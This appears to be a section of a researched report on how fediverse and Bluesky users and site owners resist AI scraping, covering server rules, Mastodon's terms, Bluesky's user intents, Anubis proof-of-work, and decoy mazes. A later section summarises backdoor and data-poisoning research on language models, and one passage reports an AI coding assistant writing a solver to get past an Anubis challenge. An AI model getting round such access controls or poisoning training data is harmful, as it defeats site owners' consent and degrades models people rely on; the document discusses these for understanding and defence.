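One of her followers has his account at city.example, so her server sends a copy to his. He reposts it, and another copy goes to library.example, where he has followers of his own. The same text is now on three servers with different rules:

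| Server | Training crawlers in robots.txt | Server rule on scraping |
|---|---|---|
| workshop.example | disallowed | forbids it |
| city.example | not mentioned | none |
| library.example | not mentioned | allows it for research |

A program that downloads the public posts on city.example also gets hers. It never contacts workshop.example, so it hasn't disobeyed that server's robots.txt, and the administrator there won't find it in the log. The rule against scraping doesn't help either. *Data Ethics in the Fediverse* (Lisker and Mihaljević, 2025) explains that the rules of a post's home server no longer govern it once it reaches another server.

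She could read the rules at city.example but cannot check every server that might receive a copy. In August 2026, mastodon.social, the original Mastodon server, had records of 121,328 others, according to mastodon.help's *Single Instance view* (2026).

She can limit the post to her followers, so strangers cannot open it at its web address. But her followers' servers still store copies, and non-followers with broken radios won't find it. Administrators also choose which servers to exchange posts with, as *Trust and Friction* (2025) describes. The administrator of workshop.example could deal only with servers that refuse scraping, but that would cut the hobbyists off from most of the network.

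It is unclear how much AI companies collect from the fediverse. Drop Site News published what it said was a whistleblower's list of about 100,000 sites and network addresses that Meta had scraped for AI training, including a number of fediverse servers. Meta denied the report. In the forum thread *Defenses against scraping, from Meta and others?*, fediverse developers discussed sample robots.txt files and proof-of-work challenges, but two of them put more hope in making fewer posts public. One noted that Mastodon has no option to keep a post on the author's own server.

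### What server rules ask for

Few servers have had any rule about data collection. *Collecting and Archiving Mastodon Data* (Wähner, Breuer and colleagues, 2024) presented early results from the most detailed count. The final version, "Don't research us", came out that August (CAIS, *Research ethics on Mastodon investigated*, 2024).

In May 2023 the researchers tried to contact all 17,390 Mastodon servers they could find. Of these, 6,838 were active, and 4,371 had rules in English. The researchers searched the rules for words such as "research", "scrape" and "privacy", then examined the 488 matching servers by hand. Only 31 had rules about collecting or using data. Most of the false matches were rules that mentioned privacy or copyright in another context.

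That is 0.7% of the servers with English rules. The share may be higher today, because the researchers collected the rules three months before OpenAI announced GPTBot, and they were looking for rules about research, not AI training. But most server rules are about how members treat each other, and the lists are short. *Federating Governance* (2026) analyses 28,910 rules from 6,660 servers, just over four per server on average.

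Some of the 31 servers refuse outright, and one rule reads "Don't index us, don't research us." A large proportion use the same sentence against scraping, which administrators probably copied from each other. One rule covers posts "from or carried by" the server, so it includes copies that arrive from elsewhere, but the administrator still can't control copies that leave. Two servers forbid bulk archiving without written consent from all users and the moderators.

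Other servers allow research under certain conditions. One tells researchers that they are probably studying human subjects, expects them to meet high ethical standards, and threatens to ban those who don't. Lisker and Mihaljević therefore overstate the result when they describe all 31 servers as refusing to be indexed or researched.

A crawler that reads only robots.txt will miss all of these rules. The newsletter *Fediverse Report* blames the lack of a machine-readable way to refuse for a recurring quarrel, in which a developer new to the fediverse builds something with people's posts and only then learns that many of those people object. Lisker and Mihaljević want the maintainers of ActivityPub, the protocol that fediverse servers use to exchange posts, to create a standard machine-readable format for server rules.

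Some Mastodon users put the hashtag #NOBOT in their profiles as an informal refusal. *Fedivertex* (2025), a dataset about fediverse networks, excludes everyone who used it. Its crawler also waited 0.4 seconds between requests to the same server and gave the researchers' contact details in its user agent. Unlike a server rule, the hashtag is chosen by each user, and other servers show it when they display the user's profile. But only collectors who know the custom will look for it.

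### Asking first

Many fediverse users think that people should ask before collecting posts, even public ones. Scholar Social, a Mastodon server for academics, turned this norm into a detailed rule. Researchers who wanted to collect data without each user's agreement had to first send the administrator their research protocol, analysis plan and ethics approval. The administrator could also ask for their code, to check that it would not slow the server down. The rule applied to any recording of activity that might surprise members afterwards.

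In 2019 Zignani, Quadri and colleagues published *Mastodon Content Warnings*, a paper with a dataset of over 5 million posts. They had downloaded the public timelines of Mastodon servers and labelled a post as inappropriate if its writer had put it behind a content warning. They knew that terms differed between servers but noted that many used Mastodon's standard ones. The dataset included 10,487 posts from Scholar Social.

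On 20 January 2020, more than forty administrators, scholars and users replied with *An Open Letter from the Mastodon Community* (2020). They quoted Scholar Social's rule and showed that the dataset was not anonymous. The researchers had disguised each user's identifier but left in the web address of each post, which contains the username. They had also released other people's posts under CC0, a Creative Commons tool for giving up one's own rights in a work. They had misunderstood the content warnings too, which Mastodon users also put on food posts, film spoilers and punchlines.

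The protest eventually succeeded. Harvard's data repository had already removed the dataset when the letter appeared, and the paper's publisher, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), withdrew the paper almost three years later. AAAI's *Statement of Removal* (2022) cites violations of terms of service and privacy law, and adds that the University of Milan's ethics committee found that a figure in the paper identified a Mastodon user. Lisker and Mihaljević question the terms-of-service claim because a server's terms legally bind only its registered users. IFTAS, an organisation that supports fediverse moderators, now refers researchers to the letter in its guidance, *Information for Researchers*.

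The letter's signatories knew who had collected the posts, so they could appeal to a university, a publisher and a data repository. Users can't do this when an undeclared scraper collects their posts, because they don't know whom to contact.

Even academics often use Mastodon data without asking permission. Lisker and Mihaljević reviewed 29 works based on data from Mastodon users. Seventeen mentioned policies, rules or terms, but few dealt with what particular servers required. One team read the terms of the 125 servers that accounted for 95% of the users in its sample. Of the seven works that published data, four used inappropriate licences. Two works sent Mastodon data to OpenAI's API, which could have exposed it to further use. When Lisker and Mihaljević checked in March 2025, at least two of the servers that these works drew on prohibited collecting data without consent, and one specifically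 banned using it for AI training.

### Mastodon's own terms

The organisation that develops Mastodon also runs two servers, mastodon.social and mastodon.online. In May 2025, Mastodon's *Updating some legal features* announced that version 4.4 would let every administrator add terms of service, and that the organisation would introduce terms on both of its servers.

In June, Mastodon emailed members a summary of new terms that would "explicitly prohibit the scraping of user data for unauthorized purposes", such as archiving and training language models. The terms were to take effect on 1 July, according to Neowin's *Mastodon updates terms of service to ban AI model training*.

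Most of the criticism that followed was about other clauses, according to Connected Places' *Fediverse Report*. The terms would have given Mastodon a permanent licence to members' posts, which members could not end even by deleting their accounts. The writer Cory Doctorow attacked a clause that required disputes to go to arbitration instead of court. Others asked who the terms covered, since posts move between servers. Eugen Rochko, Mastodon's chief executive, admitted that "the lawyers don't have experience with federated platforms". By 20 June, Mastodon had put the terms on hold.

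Other servers had to decide whether to adopt such terms. In a discussion at social.coop (2025), a Mastodon server run as a cooperative, one member feared that many administrators would adopt the problematic clauses because they came with the software. Another asked whether a server could enforce its terms when its members' posts are also stored on many other servers. social.coop's technical group decided to upgrade without terms of service for now (*Sense checks for Mastodon 4.4 update*).

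Mastodon started again with help from Neil Brown of the law firm decoded.legal, and published a draft for comment in October 2025. The resulting terms have been in force since 31 August 2026. Kollmann writes in *Announcing new Terms of Service for our servers* that they apply only to users registered on mastodon.social and mastodon.online, and that Mastodon does not want to dictate rules to other servers. The terms cover acceptable use, ownership of posts and how rights work when posts move between servers.

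Kollmann does not mention scraping or AI training in the announcement, so it is not confirmation that the 2025 ban is still in place after the rewrite. The announcement gives 1 July 2025 as the effective date of the first version, but Mastodon had paused that version before then, so the ban probably never took effect. Another update, due in December 2026, will add service rules and information that EU law requires.

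If mastodon.social banned scraping, it would refuse on behalf of far more people than a hobby server can. Mastodon.social had about 3.4 million accounts in August 2026, about 269,000 of them active in the previous month. But its current terms do not bind scrapers without an account, and they do not apply on other servers that receive its members' posts.

### Bluesky's user intents

Bluesky attaches preferences to accounts instead of servers. The network runs on the AT Protocol, which lets people use one account in many apps and gives anyone free access to the whole network's public data. A developer affiliated with Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, used that access to release a dataset of Bluesky posts. After protests, the developer apologised for the lack of transparency and consent, Yan writes in *A Spark of the Anti-AI Backlash (on Bluesky)*. Users still added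 many of the developer's colleagues to their blocklists. Yan thought the developer had good intentions, since such datasets help people study social media and improve moderation.

In March 2025 Bluesky proposed a way for users to state their wishes, which it called "user intents". Its chief executive, Jay Graber, discussed the plan at the South by Southwest conference on 10 March, as Gülen (2025), in *Is Bluesky really protecting your data or just playing the PR game*, reports. The proposal has four categories:

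| Category | What the user decides |
|---|---|
| Generative AI | whether AI developers may use her public data |
| Protocol bridging | whether services may carry her posts to networks that use other protocols, such as the fediverse |
| Bulk datasets | whether others may include her data in large collections |
| Public archiving | whether archives may preserve her posts |

In each category, a user can allow reuse, refuse it or leave her preference undefined, which is the default. Her choices apply to her whole account, in every app built on the protocol. The radio author could refuse generative AI and allow archiving, but she could not make an exception for her repair tips. Like robots.txt, the setting relies on cooperation. According to the proposal, as quoted in CCStartup's *Bluesky proposes new privacy settings for its users* (2025), the setting "does carry ethical weight, but is not legally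 enforceable".

User intents would fix part of the problem with copies. A collector who finds the radio author's post through another app could still look up her preference, because the record belongs to her account. On Mastodon, the same collector would have to work out which server the post came from and read that server's rules.

The default could matter more than the choices. *Fediverse Report* points out that most people never change their settings, so most accounts would stay at "undefined", and whoever wants the data would decide what that means. Bluesky could avoid this by setting a company-wide default, but it would then be deciding for people who use the protocol through other companies' apps. The newsletter argues that the fediverse could do better because each server could set a default that suits its members. For example, a photo server for close friends might refuse all reuse,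 while a server for writers who want readers might allow more. Members could still change their own settings.

A developer who writes as ngerakines notes that the single AI category also doesn't distinguish people who object only to training from people who object to every AI use. He has designed a more detailed record that separates training from grounding and lets users make exceptions for a particular company or type of content. Aaron Steven White gives the example of a user who wants to refuse commercial training but let academics use her photos to fine-tune a model, a preference she could not express under the Bluesky proposal.

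Many users reacted to the proposal with anger. Some thought Bluesky was going back on its assurance not to train AI on their posts, according to BusinessGhana's *Bluesky users debate plans around user data and AI training*, and one wrote, "Oh, hell no!" A post titled *Bluesky To Sell Your Content To AI Data Miners* took the proposal as a sign that the company planned deals with AI developers. According to Slashdot's *BlueSky Proposes 'New Standard' for When Scraping Data for AI Training*, Graber answered that these developers were already scraping public data from across the web, including Bluesky. The fear of a sale is understandable after what happened at Reddit and Tumblr, but Bluesky has much less to sell, because anyone can already collect its public posts for free.

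Molly White called user intents a good proposal and found it strange that people attacked Bluesky as if it were inviting scrapers in. She wrote that the scraping was already happening and that the proposal would let users say what they thought of it. She is doubtful about enforcement, because both user intents and the Creative Commons signals depend on companies wanting to behave well, and some AI companies have ignored robots.txt or trained on pirated material. She doesn't expect a technical standard to solve this by itself, but she would like the people who propose such signals to acknowledge that someone will have to enforce them, and to suggest how.

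In April 2026 ngerakines still described user intents as a proposal. People can try them through the *ATProto User Intents / AI-PREF Demo*, which has a page for recording preferences and a modified Bluesky app that translates those preferences into the IETF's draft usage signals.

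## Server blocks, proof-of-work challenges and decoy pages

Robots.txt, usage signals and server rules all depend on the collector's cooperation. A site owner who doesn't expect cooperation can have her server reject scrapers, make every browser do a small computation before it gets a page, or lead suspected scrapers into a maze of worthless pages. These measures can reduce a server's load considerably, at least for a while. Undeclared scrapers that use home internet connections are the main problem on sites such as git.kernel.org, and the measures are least effective against them.

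### Blocking by name, address or network

The simplest block rejects requests by user agent, the name a program sends with each request. Returning an error takes the server almost no work, so the block reduces load as well as withholding the page. Unlike a line in robots.txt, it also stops programs that send their real user agent but ignore the file, such as Bytespider. But a scraper can get past it by sending Chrome's user agent instead.

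A scraper can fake its name more easily than its address, because the server sends the page to the address that requested it. So when the scrapers on git.kernel.org began to pose as browsers, Ryabitsev banned their addresses. He could recognise them by their requests, since no one using a Windows computer would click on every commit in an abandoned eight-year-old copy of Linux. When the scrapers spread across whole blocks of neighbouring addresses, he banned entire networks, such as those of cloud companies, on the grounds that a machine in Google's data centre that identified itself as Firefox was not really someone's browser. This occasionally blocked a harmless program too, such as one that checked the links in commits.

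Network bans stopped working when scrapers moved to home and mobile connections. During a surge in August 2026, git.kernel.org received 40,000 requests a minute. A limit on requests per address would have stopped that traffic if it had all come from one address. Spread over 8,000 addresses, it comes to five requests a minute from each, no more than a developer might make while looking into a bug.

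Banning these addresses afterwards only lengthens the firewall's list, because they don't return. Scraping traffic may also come through someone's television, since some smart-TV apps contain software that rents out the owner's internet connection. If Ryabitsev banned the internet provider's whole network, he would lock out all its other customers.

A service such as Cloudflare can more easily spot these visitors because it sees the traffic of many sites. Five requests to one site reveal very little, but the same address may be sending five requests to each of a thousand other sites. IFTAS's guidance for fediverse hosts points to Cloudflare and its competitor Fastly for this kind of blocking. Site owners have to route all their traffic through one of these companies, which is why Mataroa hesitated.

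According to Cloudflare's *Perplexity is using stealth, undeclared crawlers to evade website no-crawl directives* (2025), Perplexity appeared to switch to its undeclared crawlers when its declared one was blocked. A site owner who blocks a declared crawler may therefore get an undeclared one instead, which is harder to recognise and to complain about.

### How Anubis handles a request

Anubis, the best-known proof-of-work challenge for small sites, began as Xe Iaso's attempt to protect a Git server from scrapers. Iaso had first tried robots.txt, blocks on known user agents and traffic filters. According to Slashdot, the scrapers kept changing names and addresses, and Iaso moved the server behind a VPN, where the public couldn't reach it, before writing Anubis to reopen it.

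Iaso released the program in January 2025. By July, people had downloaded it nearly 200,000 times, and UNESCO, GNOME and the video software project FFmpeg were using it, according to 404 Media's *The Open-Source Software Saving the Internet From AI Bot Scrapers*. Kernel.org put it in front of its code and its mailing-list archive the same year.

The idea behind proof-of-work challenges comes from Hashcash, a proposal from the 1990s to make the sender's computer do a small calculation for each email. The work is trivial for someone who writes ten emails a day but adds up for a spammer who sends ten million.

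Iaso's *Block AI scrapers with Anubis* describes how Anubis sits in front of a code server and receives each request first. It checks whether the user agent contains the word "Mozilla", which nearly all browsers include for historical reasons and nearly all scrapers include to pass as browsers. In the original design, a request without the word goes straight through, so the Git program can still clone projects. A scraper could also leave the word out, but Iaso judged that very few did.

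The developer's browser sends the word, so Anubis looks for a cookie from an earlier visit. It finds none and sends back a short challenge page. The code server has not done any work yet, so it has not built the commit page.

A script on the challenge page requests a challenge, which is a string of characters that Anubis derives from details of the request and the time. The script adds a number to the end of the string and computes a hash of the result. A hash is a fixed-length string that a formula (here SHA-256) produces from any input. Even a slight change to the input gives a completely different hash, so the only known way to find a hash that starts with enough zeros is to try one number after another. The script does this until it finds one, then sends its answer to Anubis.

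Anubis adds the same number to the same string, hashes it once and compares the result with the browser's, which may have taken tens of thousands of hashes to find. If the answer is right, Anubis gives the browser a cookie with a digital signature, which nobody can forge without the server's secret key. The browser requests the commit again with the cookie, and Anubis passes the request to the code server. The cookie lasts a week, so the developer can open other pages without delay, although Anubis rechecks the original answer on some requests, chosen at random.

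The browser also reports how long it took to solve the challenge. *What Anubis actually does*, an analysis of the program's source code, explains that an administrator can use these times to find visitors that solve the challenge too fast to be ordinary browsers.

### The cost of the computation

The difficulty setting is the number of zeros the hash must start with. Anubis writes hashes in hexadecimal, which has 16 digits, so the chance that any one digit is zero is 1 in 16. At difficulty 4, the first four digits must all be zero, and the chance of that is 1 in 16⁴, or 1 in 65,536. A browser therefore has to compute 65,536 hashes on average, though about one browser in twenty needs more than three times as many.

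How long this takes depends on the device and the software. On Hacker News, semiquaver and other iPhone owners reported about 100,000 hashes a second in the phone's browser. Zakaria (2026), in *Who does Anubis actually stop?*, assumes 500,000 for a typical browser and 50 million for native code, which runs directly on the machine instead of inside a browser. In between is the small free machine on Google's cloud service that Ormandy, in *Anubis*, measured at about 2.1 million. These speeds give the following average times:

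| Difficulty | Average hashes | iPhone browser | Zakaria's typical browser | Free cloud machine | Native code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 65,536 | 0.7 seconds | 0.13 seconds | 0.03 seconds | 0.001 seconds |
| 5 | 1,048,576 | 10 seconds | 2 seconds | 0.5 seconds | 0.02 seconds |
| 6 | 16,777,216 | 2.8 minutes | 34 seconds | 8 seconds | 0.3 seconds |

Each step up in difficulty multiplies the work by 16, so an administrator who finds difficulty 5 too weak must either keep it or make some phone users wait for minutes. Iaso wrote in semiquaver's thread that a new kind of challenge, in development for a year, would count zeros in binary, so each step would only double the work.

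If a scraper solved a new difficulty-5 challenge for each of a million commit pages, the hashing would take a little under six hours of computing with native code. At about two cents an hour, that would cost roughly ten cents. A scraper running ordinary browsers at Zakaria's speed would need 24 days of computing, which would cost about ten dollars.

The server does much more work than the native scraper. Building a commit page on git.kernel.org takes about 0.7 seconds, so a million pages take some 190 hours. The scraper spends about 3% as long on hashing, even in the worst case for it, assumed here, where it never reuses a cookie. An iPhone user waits ten seconds to read one page.

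### Why a cheap puzzle might still work

Ormandy concludes from similar arithmetic that proof of work makes no sense against AI companies. He assumed that 11,508 sites run Anubis, based on the number of people who had starred it on the code-hosting site GitHub. At difficulty 4, his free cloud machine could solve one challenge for each site in about six minutes, at a cost he puts at approximately nothing, and the cookies would be valid for a week.

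His calculation assumes that a scraper needs only one cookie per site. Defenders of Anubis reply that many scrapers discard their cookies, and that keeping them is of limited use. NobodyNada points out that Anubis ties each cookie to the visitor's IP address. A scraper that keeps changing address to stay under a site's limits has to solve a new challenge each time, while a reader who stays at one address solves it once a week.

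A commenter called Symbiote had just seen scraping with over a million requests from more than 500,000 addresses. Someone who replied estimated that, at about a second per solution, half a million cookies would take up to 138 hours of computing, or $2 to $3 for the site, and that scraping every site that runs Anubis this way would cost around $30,000. On Ormandy's free machine at difficulty 4, the same half a million cookies would take a little over four hours. Tying cookies to addresses raises the cost of scraping because each address needs its own solution, but probably by less than the reply estimated.

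The same person conceded that $30,000 might be far too little to matter to AI investors. Another commenter in semiquaver's thread argued that training a model on a page costs a hundred to a thousand times as much as solving the challenge for it. If so, no challenge easy enough for a phone to solve would deter a serious AI developer.

Iaso's better argument is that most scrapers cannot run JavaScript, the language of the challenge script, so they never reach the puzzle. They fetch the challenge page, find no links to follow and leave. Running a full browser for every request takes much more memory than downloading text, which is presumably why so many scrapers do without one. On this view, Anubis works mainly because it requires a modern browser, and the hashing contributes little. One critic in the thread made the same point and urged Iaso to stop refining the puzzle.

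Ormandy's article also drew practical objections. In *Why are anime catgirls blocking my access to the Linux kernel?*, a discussion Helithumper posted, one person said that Anubis could not work in theory but that many site owners reported that it did. (The catgirl is the mascot on Anubis's challenge page.) Another thought Ormandy had underestimated how many badly written crawlers there are. A careless crawler that requests the same site several times a second causes more trouble than a competent one, and a modest obstacle is enough to stop it.

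This defence is weak because somebody only has to write a solver once. Zakaria met Anubis when he asked an AI coding assistant to read a discussion on kernel.org's mailing-list archive. The assistant wrote a program that solved the challenge and got him the text. Semiquaver used AI to build a solver for his own phone in about ten minutes, because the FFmpeg mailing list had raised the difficulty to 6 and he could no longer use it. Neither man was scraping on a large scale, but both cases show that the programming work, which used to protect sites better than the hashing did, now takes little effort too.

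Some commenters suggested switching to the kind of puzzle that the cryptocurrency Monero uses, which needs a lot of memory and so narrows the gap between an ordinary computer and specialised hardware. Others thought the cookie was the useful part, because it lets the server monitor a visitor's session. If a visitor solves the challenge and then behaves like a bot, the server can cancel the cookie, and the scraper has to start again from another address. But if a scraper makes only four or five requests from each address, the server has little behaviour to judge.

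On *Making sure you're not a bot!*, the page that visitors see while they wait, Iaso's company Techaro describes Anubis as a compromise and a "good enough" placeholder. It is meant to allow time to develop methods that recognise automated browsers by other signs, so that most people never have to see a challenge.

### Anubis at kernel.org

The longest public record of how Anubis performs comes from kernel.org. In 2025 Ryabitsev announced that he would introduce Anubis there at difficulty 4 (Ryabitsev-Prime). When someone asked almost a week after it went live whether it had reduced the load, he replied, "Yes, dramatically," and called it the most effective way of dealing with crawlers at the time (Ryabitsev-Prime).

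The bots stayed away for a few months, then came back and solved the challenge at difficulty 4. Ryabitsev raised the difficulty to 5, which took several seconds on a phone and made it uncomfortably warm. This kept the bots out for a few more months, until they solved that too. He has not raised it to 6, because that would leave the site usable only to "extremely patient people", as Ryabitsev-Prime put it.

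By late August 2026, the challenge was stopping only about two-thirds of requests for commit pages, and some two million a day got through. Earlier that month, Ryabitsev-Prime had reported that Anubis and an analysis of suspicious requests together removed about 45% of traffic, leaving around seven million requests a day that he attributed to bots. He calls the seven million figure a guess because the bots look and act like real browsers, and the two counts may cover different periods and kinds of request. Both support the conclusion that Anubis still blocks a large part of the traffic but has lost much of its early effect.

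Scrapers need very little computing power for the requests that get through. Solving two million challenges a day at difficulty 5 would occupy about half of one processor core with native code, compared with the 14 to 16 cores that kernel.org uses to build the pages. If the scrapers run ordinary browsers instead, they would need nearly 50 cores. Nobody outside the scraping operations knows which method they use. Ryabitsev accepts that the home connections may only relay traffic while a central group of faster machines does the hashing.

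Anubis has also failed in smaller ways. At first it challenged one of the Linux developers' own automated testing systems, whose name contained the word "bot". Ormandy found that he could reuse one solution to get a second cookie the next day, and the maintainer fixed this within minutes of his report.

Ryabitsev is now reducing what there is to scrape by turning off site features that create huge numbers of URLs and restricting those that use a lot of computing power, at least for visitors who haven't logged in. He dislikes doing this because everyone loses those features, but it reduces the load from every scraper that gets through, which a harder puzzle would not do.

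### What a crawler finds in a maze

Some site owners prefer to let scrapers in and serve them decoy pages, which are worthless generated pages that only crawlers are expected to visit. Three well-known programs do this in different ways and for different purposes.

A pseudonymous programmer released the program Nepenthes in January 2025 and named it after a genus of carnivorous plants, according to 404 Media's *Developer Creates Infinite Maze That Traps AI Training Bots*. It serves crawlers pages of links that lead only to more such pages. It generates each page on request but always produces the same page for the same address, so the site looks like a large collection of ordinary files. It sends each page slowly to waste the crawler's time and limit the load on the server.

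The owner can also fill the pages with "Markov babble", text made by a program that picks each word according to how often it follows the previous one in some sample text. The sentences look like English at a glance but mean nothing. The author hoped they would damage any model trained on them.

Iocaine, by Gergely Nagy, started as a similar garbage generator and now also decides which visitors receive the garbage. As Nagy explained in an interview with Open Source Security (2026), a script examines each request. If the visitor looks like a scraper, iocaine generates a page of nonsense with about a dozen links to more nonsense. Otherwise, it returns a special error code that signals the web server in front of it to send the real page, so iocaine never handles the site's real content. It can also present a proof-of-work challenge, but the documentation for *iocaine 3.5.1* recommends this only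 as a last resort.

Nagy feeds the bots instead of turning them away because he noticed that they disguise themselves less and crawl at a steady pace as long as they receive plausible-looking pages, LinuxLinks reports. He also admits that feeding them gives him "warm, fuzzy feelings". Cloudflare's *Trapping misbehaving bots in an AI Labyrinth* (2025) similarly observes that a block alerts the scraper's operator and prompts a change of method.

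Cloudflare's AI Labyrinth adds hidden links to a customer's pages when it suspects that a visitor is a scraper. The links lead to pages that an AI model wrote in advance. Cloudflare made these pages factual to avoid spreading misinformation, but they are unrelated to the customer's site. A person would not see the links, so Cloudflare treats any visitor that follows four in a row as a bot. According to the product's documentation, *AI Labyrinth*, Cloudflare then shares the bot's details with all customers who block AI bots. Detecting bots may be a more useful function than feeding them decoy pages. Any customer can turn on AI Labyrinth for free.

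The links into the maze carry a "nofollow" tag, which means crawlers should not follow them. A crawler that respects such tags will not enter it.

### What the host pays

How much work a decoy saves a server depends on the page it replaces. *Feeding the Crawlers* (Silvers, 2026), presented in July, describes an experiment in which a server produced each fake page in about 10 milliseconds. A commit page on git.kernel.org takes nearly 70 times as long, so a code server that sent scrapers decoys instead would save almost all of that work. Nagy has tuned iocaine so that serving a page of garbage takes about as much work as sending a static file. The radio author's blog already consists of static files, so serving decoys would take her server about as much work and use the same bandwidth.

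Decoys can also attract more visits, because a maze never runs out of pages. Silvers built a website for a fictitious company with tens of billions of possible addresses, published a robots.txt file and did not limit any crawler. The site answered a billion requests in five months, almost all for different pages. Traffic peaked at about 1,500 requests a second, and crawling that Silvers attributes to Alibaba's Qwen once overwhelmed the server.

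| Crawler | Requests to Silvers's site |
|---|---|
| Alibaba Qwen | 248 million |
| GPTBot | 151 million |
| Tencent | 97 million |
| ClaudeBot | 63 million |
| Amazonbot | 42 million |
| Meta-ExternalAgent | 33 million |

Silvers wanted visitors, so none of this counts as disobedience, but it shows that the largest companies' crawlers will keep fetching generated pages by the million. Nepenthes's creator claimed in early 2025 that only OpenAI's crawler had escaped his maze, according to *AI haters build tarpits to trap and trick AI scrapers*, but OpenAI's GPTBot fetched about a million of Silvers's pages a day. The Alibaba crawler falsely identified itself as Chrome on an Android phone, so a block by name would have missed it. It also falsely listed a Google search as the source of every visit.

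Another site owner had a better experience. *How a Nonsense Maze Trap Revealed LLM Training Scrapers*, a summary that chmaynard posted, describes a programmer whose maze soon received 99.9% of all requests to his server. The total number of requests stayed the same because the maze diverted bots that were already visiting. The programmer ran his maze on an existing site, whereas Silvers spread his over dozens of subdomains, and Silvers suspects that many crawlers treat each subdomain as a separate website with its own allowance. An owner who tries a maze should therefore cap its traffic and check whether total requests rise.

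The other risk is to the site's place in search results. Nepenthes doesn't distinguish AI crawlers from search crawlers, and OSnews warns that it will "definitely" get a site removed from search results and keep the processor busy. An owner can lower this risk by closing the maze to crawlers in robots.txt and tagging its links, so that only crawlers that break the rules enter. Herman of Bear tagged his decoy pages this way and enjoyed watching the counter go up, but he doesn't run them on any project he cares about.

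### Whether decoys harm AI models

No public evidence shows that a maze of this kind has made any AI model worse. AI companies publish little about their training data, so outsiders would struggle to detect a small effect. An effect is also unlikely, because text that repeats itself or doesn't read like normal prose is among the easiest for developers to filter out before training. Silvers's site assembles its pages from fixed lists of prepared text, so software that looks for near-duplicates would probably discard most of them.

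Research on bad training text points to two kinds of damage, one of which is a general loss of quality. Xing, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"!*, gave existing models further training on short, popular posts from the social network X. As the share of this junk rose from none to all of the added text, the score on a reasoning test fell from 74.9 to 57.2. Such an effect takes a great deal of junk, and a few thousand pages of babble from hobbyists' servers would be a negligible share of trillions of words of training text, even if every page got past the filters.

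The other kind is a backdoor, a hidden response that appears only when a prompt contains a certain phrase. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando et al., 2025) found that 250 documents were enough to make models produce gibberish when they saw the phrase. The number was about the same for models of 600 million and 13 billion parameters, although the larger model had trained on over 20 times as much clean text. For that model, the 250 documents made up about 0.00016% of the training data.

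This result doesn't show that Nepenthes or iocaine can damage a model, though people who want to poison AI models sometimes take it as encouragement. The documents in the experiment were designed to teach one specific response, which random babble doesn't do, and the models otherwise worked normally. The researchers also put their documents directly in the training data, while a website owner can't know whether a page will survive the filters. If someone did succeed, the model's users would suffer along with the company that scraped the site.

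Decoys have limited reach as a protest because only crawlers and people who read the server's log see them. Their developers compensate by publicising the software, and iocaine's slogan is "The deadliest poison known to AI". Other projects show their nonsense to everyone. Silvers names the *Journal of Astrological Big Data Ecology*, which publishes fictional scholarly articles to mislead AI models and search engines. These articles can reach a human audience, but they can also mislead people who find them through a search and don't notice that they are jokes.

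## Whom the defences shut out

Defences against AI scrapers also stop people and programs that have nothing to do with AI. Some readers' browsers fail the challenges, and so do volunteer archivists' crawlers. Small search engines lose access when site owners admit only the crawlers they have heard of. An owner can also remove her own site from Google by choosing a setting she thought affected only AI training.

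### Readers who fail the challenge

Archive Team, a volunteer group that saves websites before they disappear, notes on its wiki that an ordinary browser fails Anubis if its user has turned off JavaScript or cookies. The Tor Browser, which hides where its users are, fails at its "Safest" setting. Some people who use that setting have good reason to fear being tracked. If they know about it, they can use a browser extension to get through.

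Old phones can run the script, but slowly. At kernel.org's difficulty, a phone a tenth as fast as an iPhone would need nearly two minutes on average, and more than five minutes on one visit in twenty. Delays this long justify the worry of Norris Byrd, whose father reads his blog on an old phone.

There is less evidence about assistive software. Mike Masnick of Techdirt warns that letting sites block any tool that comes between a reader and a page could break the tools blind people depend on, but he gives no example. A screen reader, which reads pages aloud, normally works through an ordinary browser, so Anubis should not stop it. AI assistants that describe or simplify a page are more likely to be blocked, because they often fetch it from their maker's servers. A site that blocks ChatGPT-User, for example, also blocks these requests when they come from ChatGPT.

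Nobody knows how many readers the challenges turn away. *Resisting the crawl* (2025) reports that only 3.2% of requests passed when GNOME put Anubis in front of its code server, and takes this as a sign that most of the traffic was automated. It probably was, but a reader who gave up would also count as a failed request. If one in a hundred failed requests came from a person, Anubis stopped about one human request for every three requests it let through.

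Two anonymous commenters on Masnick's article describe people having trouble with websites. One recalls being asked to prove they were human while looking for a new release of OpenWrt, software for home routers. The other tells of grandparents with ordinary browser settings who gave up on a news site because they had no idea what to do, but doesn't identify the defence.

Blocking a whole country shuts out far more people. An administrator at pagure.io, a host for open-source code, blocked all of Brazil, including legitimate users. *Resisting the crawl* reports that the bots then moved on to Koji, the system that builds software packages for Fedora Linux, and caused an outage.

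### Archivists

Personal sites often vanish when their owners die or stop paying for the domain, so an archive may hold the only remaining copy. Archive Team's main crawler, ArchiveBot, had "Mozilla" in its user agent, as browsers do, so Anubis challenged it, and it failed the challenge. Much as scrapers do, the volunteers changed the bot's name to get past the filter, temporarily using that of curl, a common download program that Anubis doesn't challenge. But some sites reject any visitor that doesn't look like a browser, and ArchiveBot can't save those under its new name. A second archiving bot, mnbot, gets past Anubis only with what the wiki calls its "stealth" user agent.

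Anubis admits Save Page Now, which lets anyone ask the Internet Archive to store a page. The Archive is a non-profit whose Wayback Machine holds more than a trillion archived pages, and its trouble comes from publishers that deliberately refuse it. Deck and Tameez (2026), in *More than 340 local news outlets are limiting the Internet Archive’s access*, found that McClatchy, Tribune Publishing and other large American newspaper chains were restricting its crawlers. heise's *Fighting AI training* puts the worldwide total at 382 news sites in May 2026, including Le Monde and El País, up more than 50% from January. Most of the sites belong to five American media groups, so a few corporate decisions explain most of the increase.

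The count relies on robots.txt files, so it misses other kinds of refusal. The New York Times also uses technical measures against the Archive's crawler, according to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group.

The publishers fear that AI companies will take their articles from the Archive instead of from their own sites. None has confirmed to Deck and Tameez that this has happened. J. Emory Parker, a data editor at the health news site Stat, still called the blocks rational in a comment that Nieman Lab quotes, though he also said they "absolutely" suck. He thinks AI scraping has broken the informal understanding that made the Archive possible.

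The blocks make sense for a publisher partly because most of the harm falls on other people. The EFF points out that an archived page is often the only reliable record of how a story first appeared. Suppose a blogger criticises an article in her local paper, and the paper later rewrites it. Without an archived copy, her readers can't check whether she quoted it fairly. Mark Graham of the Internet Archive answered the publishers in Techdirt's *Preserving The Web Is Not The Problem. Losing It Is* (2026).

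### Small search engines, feed readers and research

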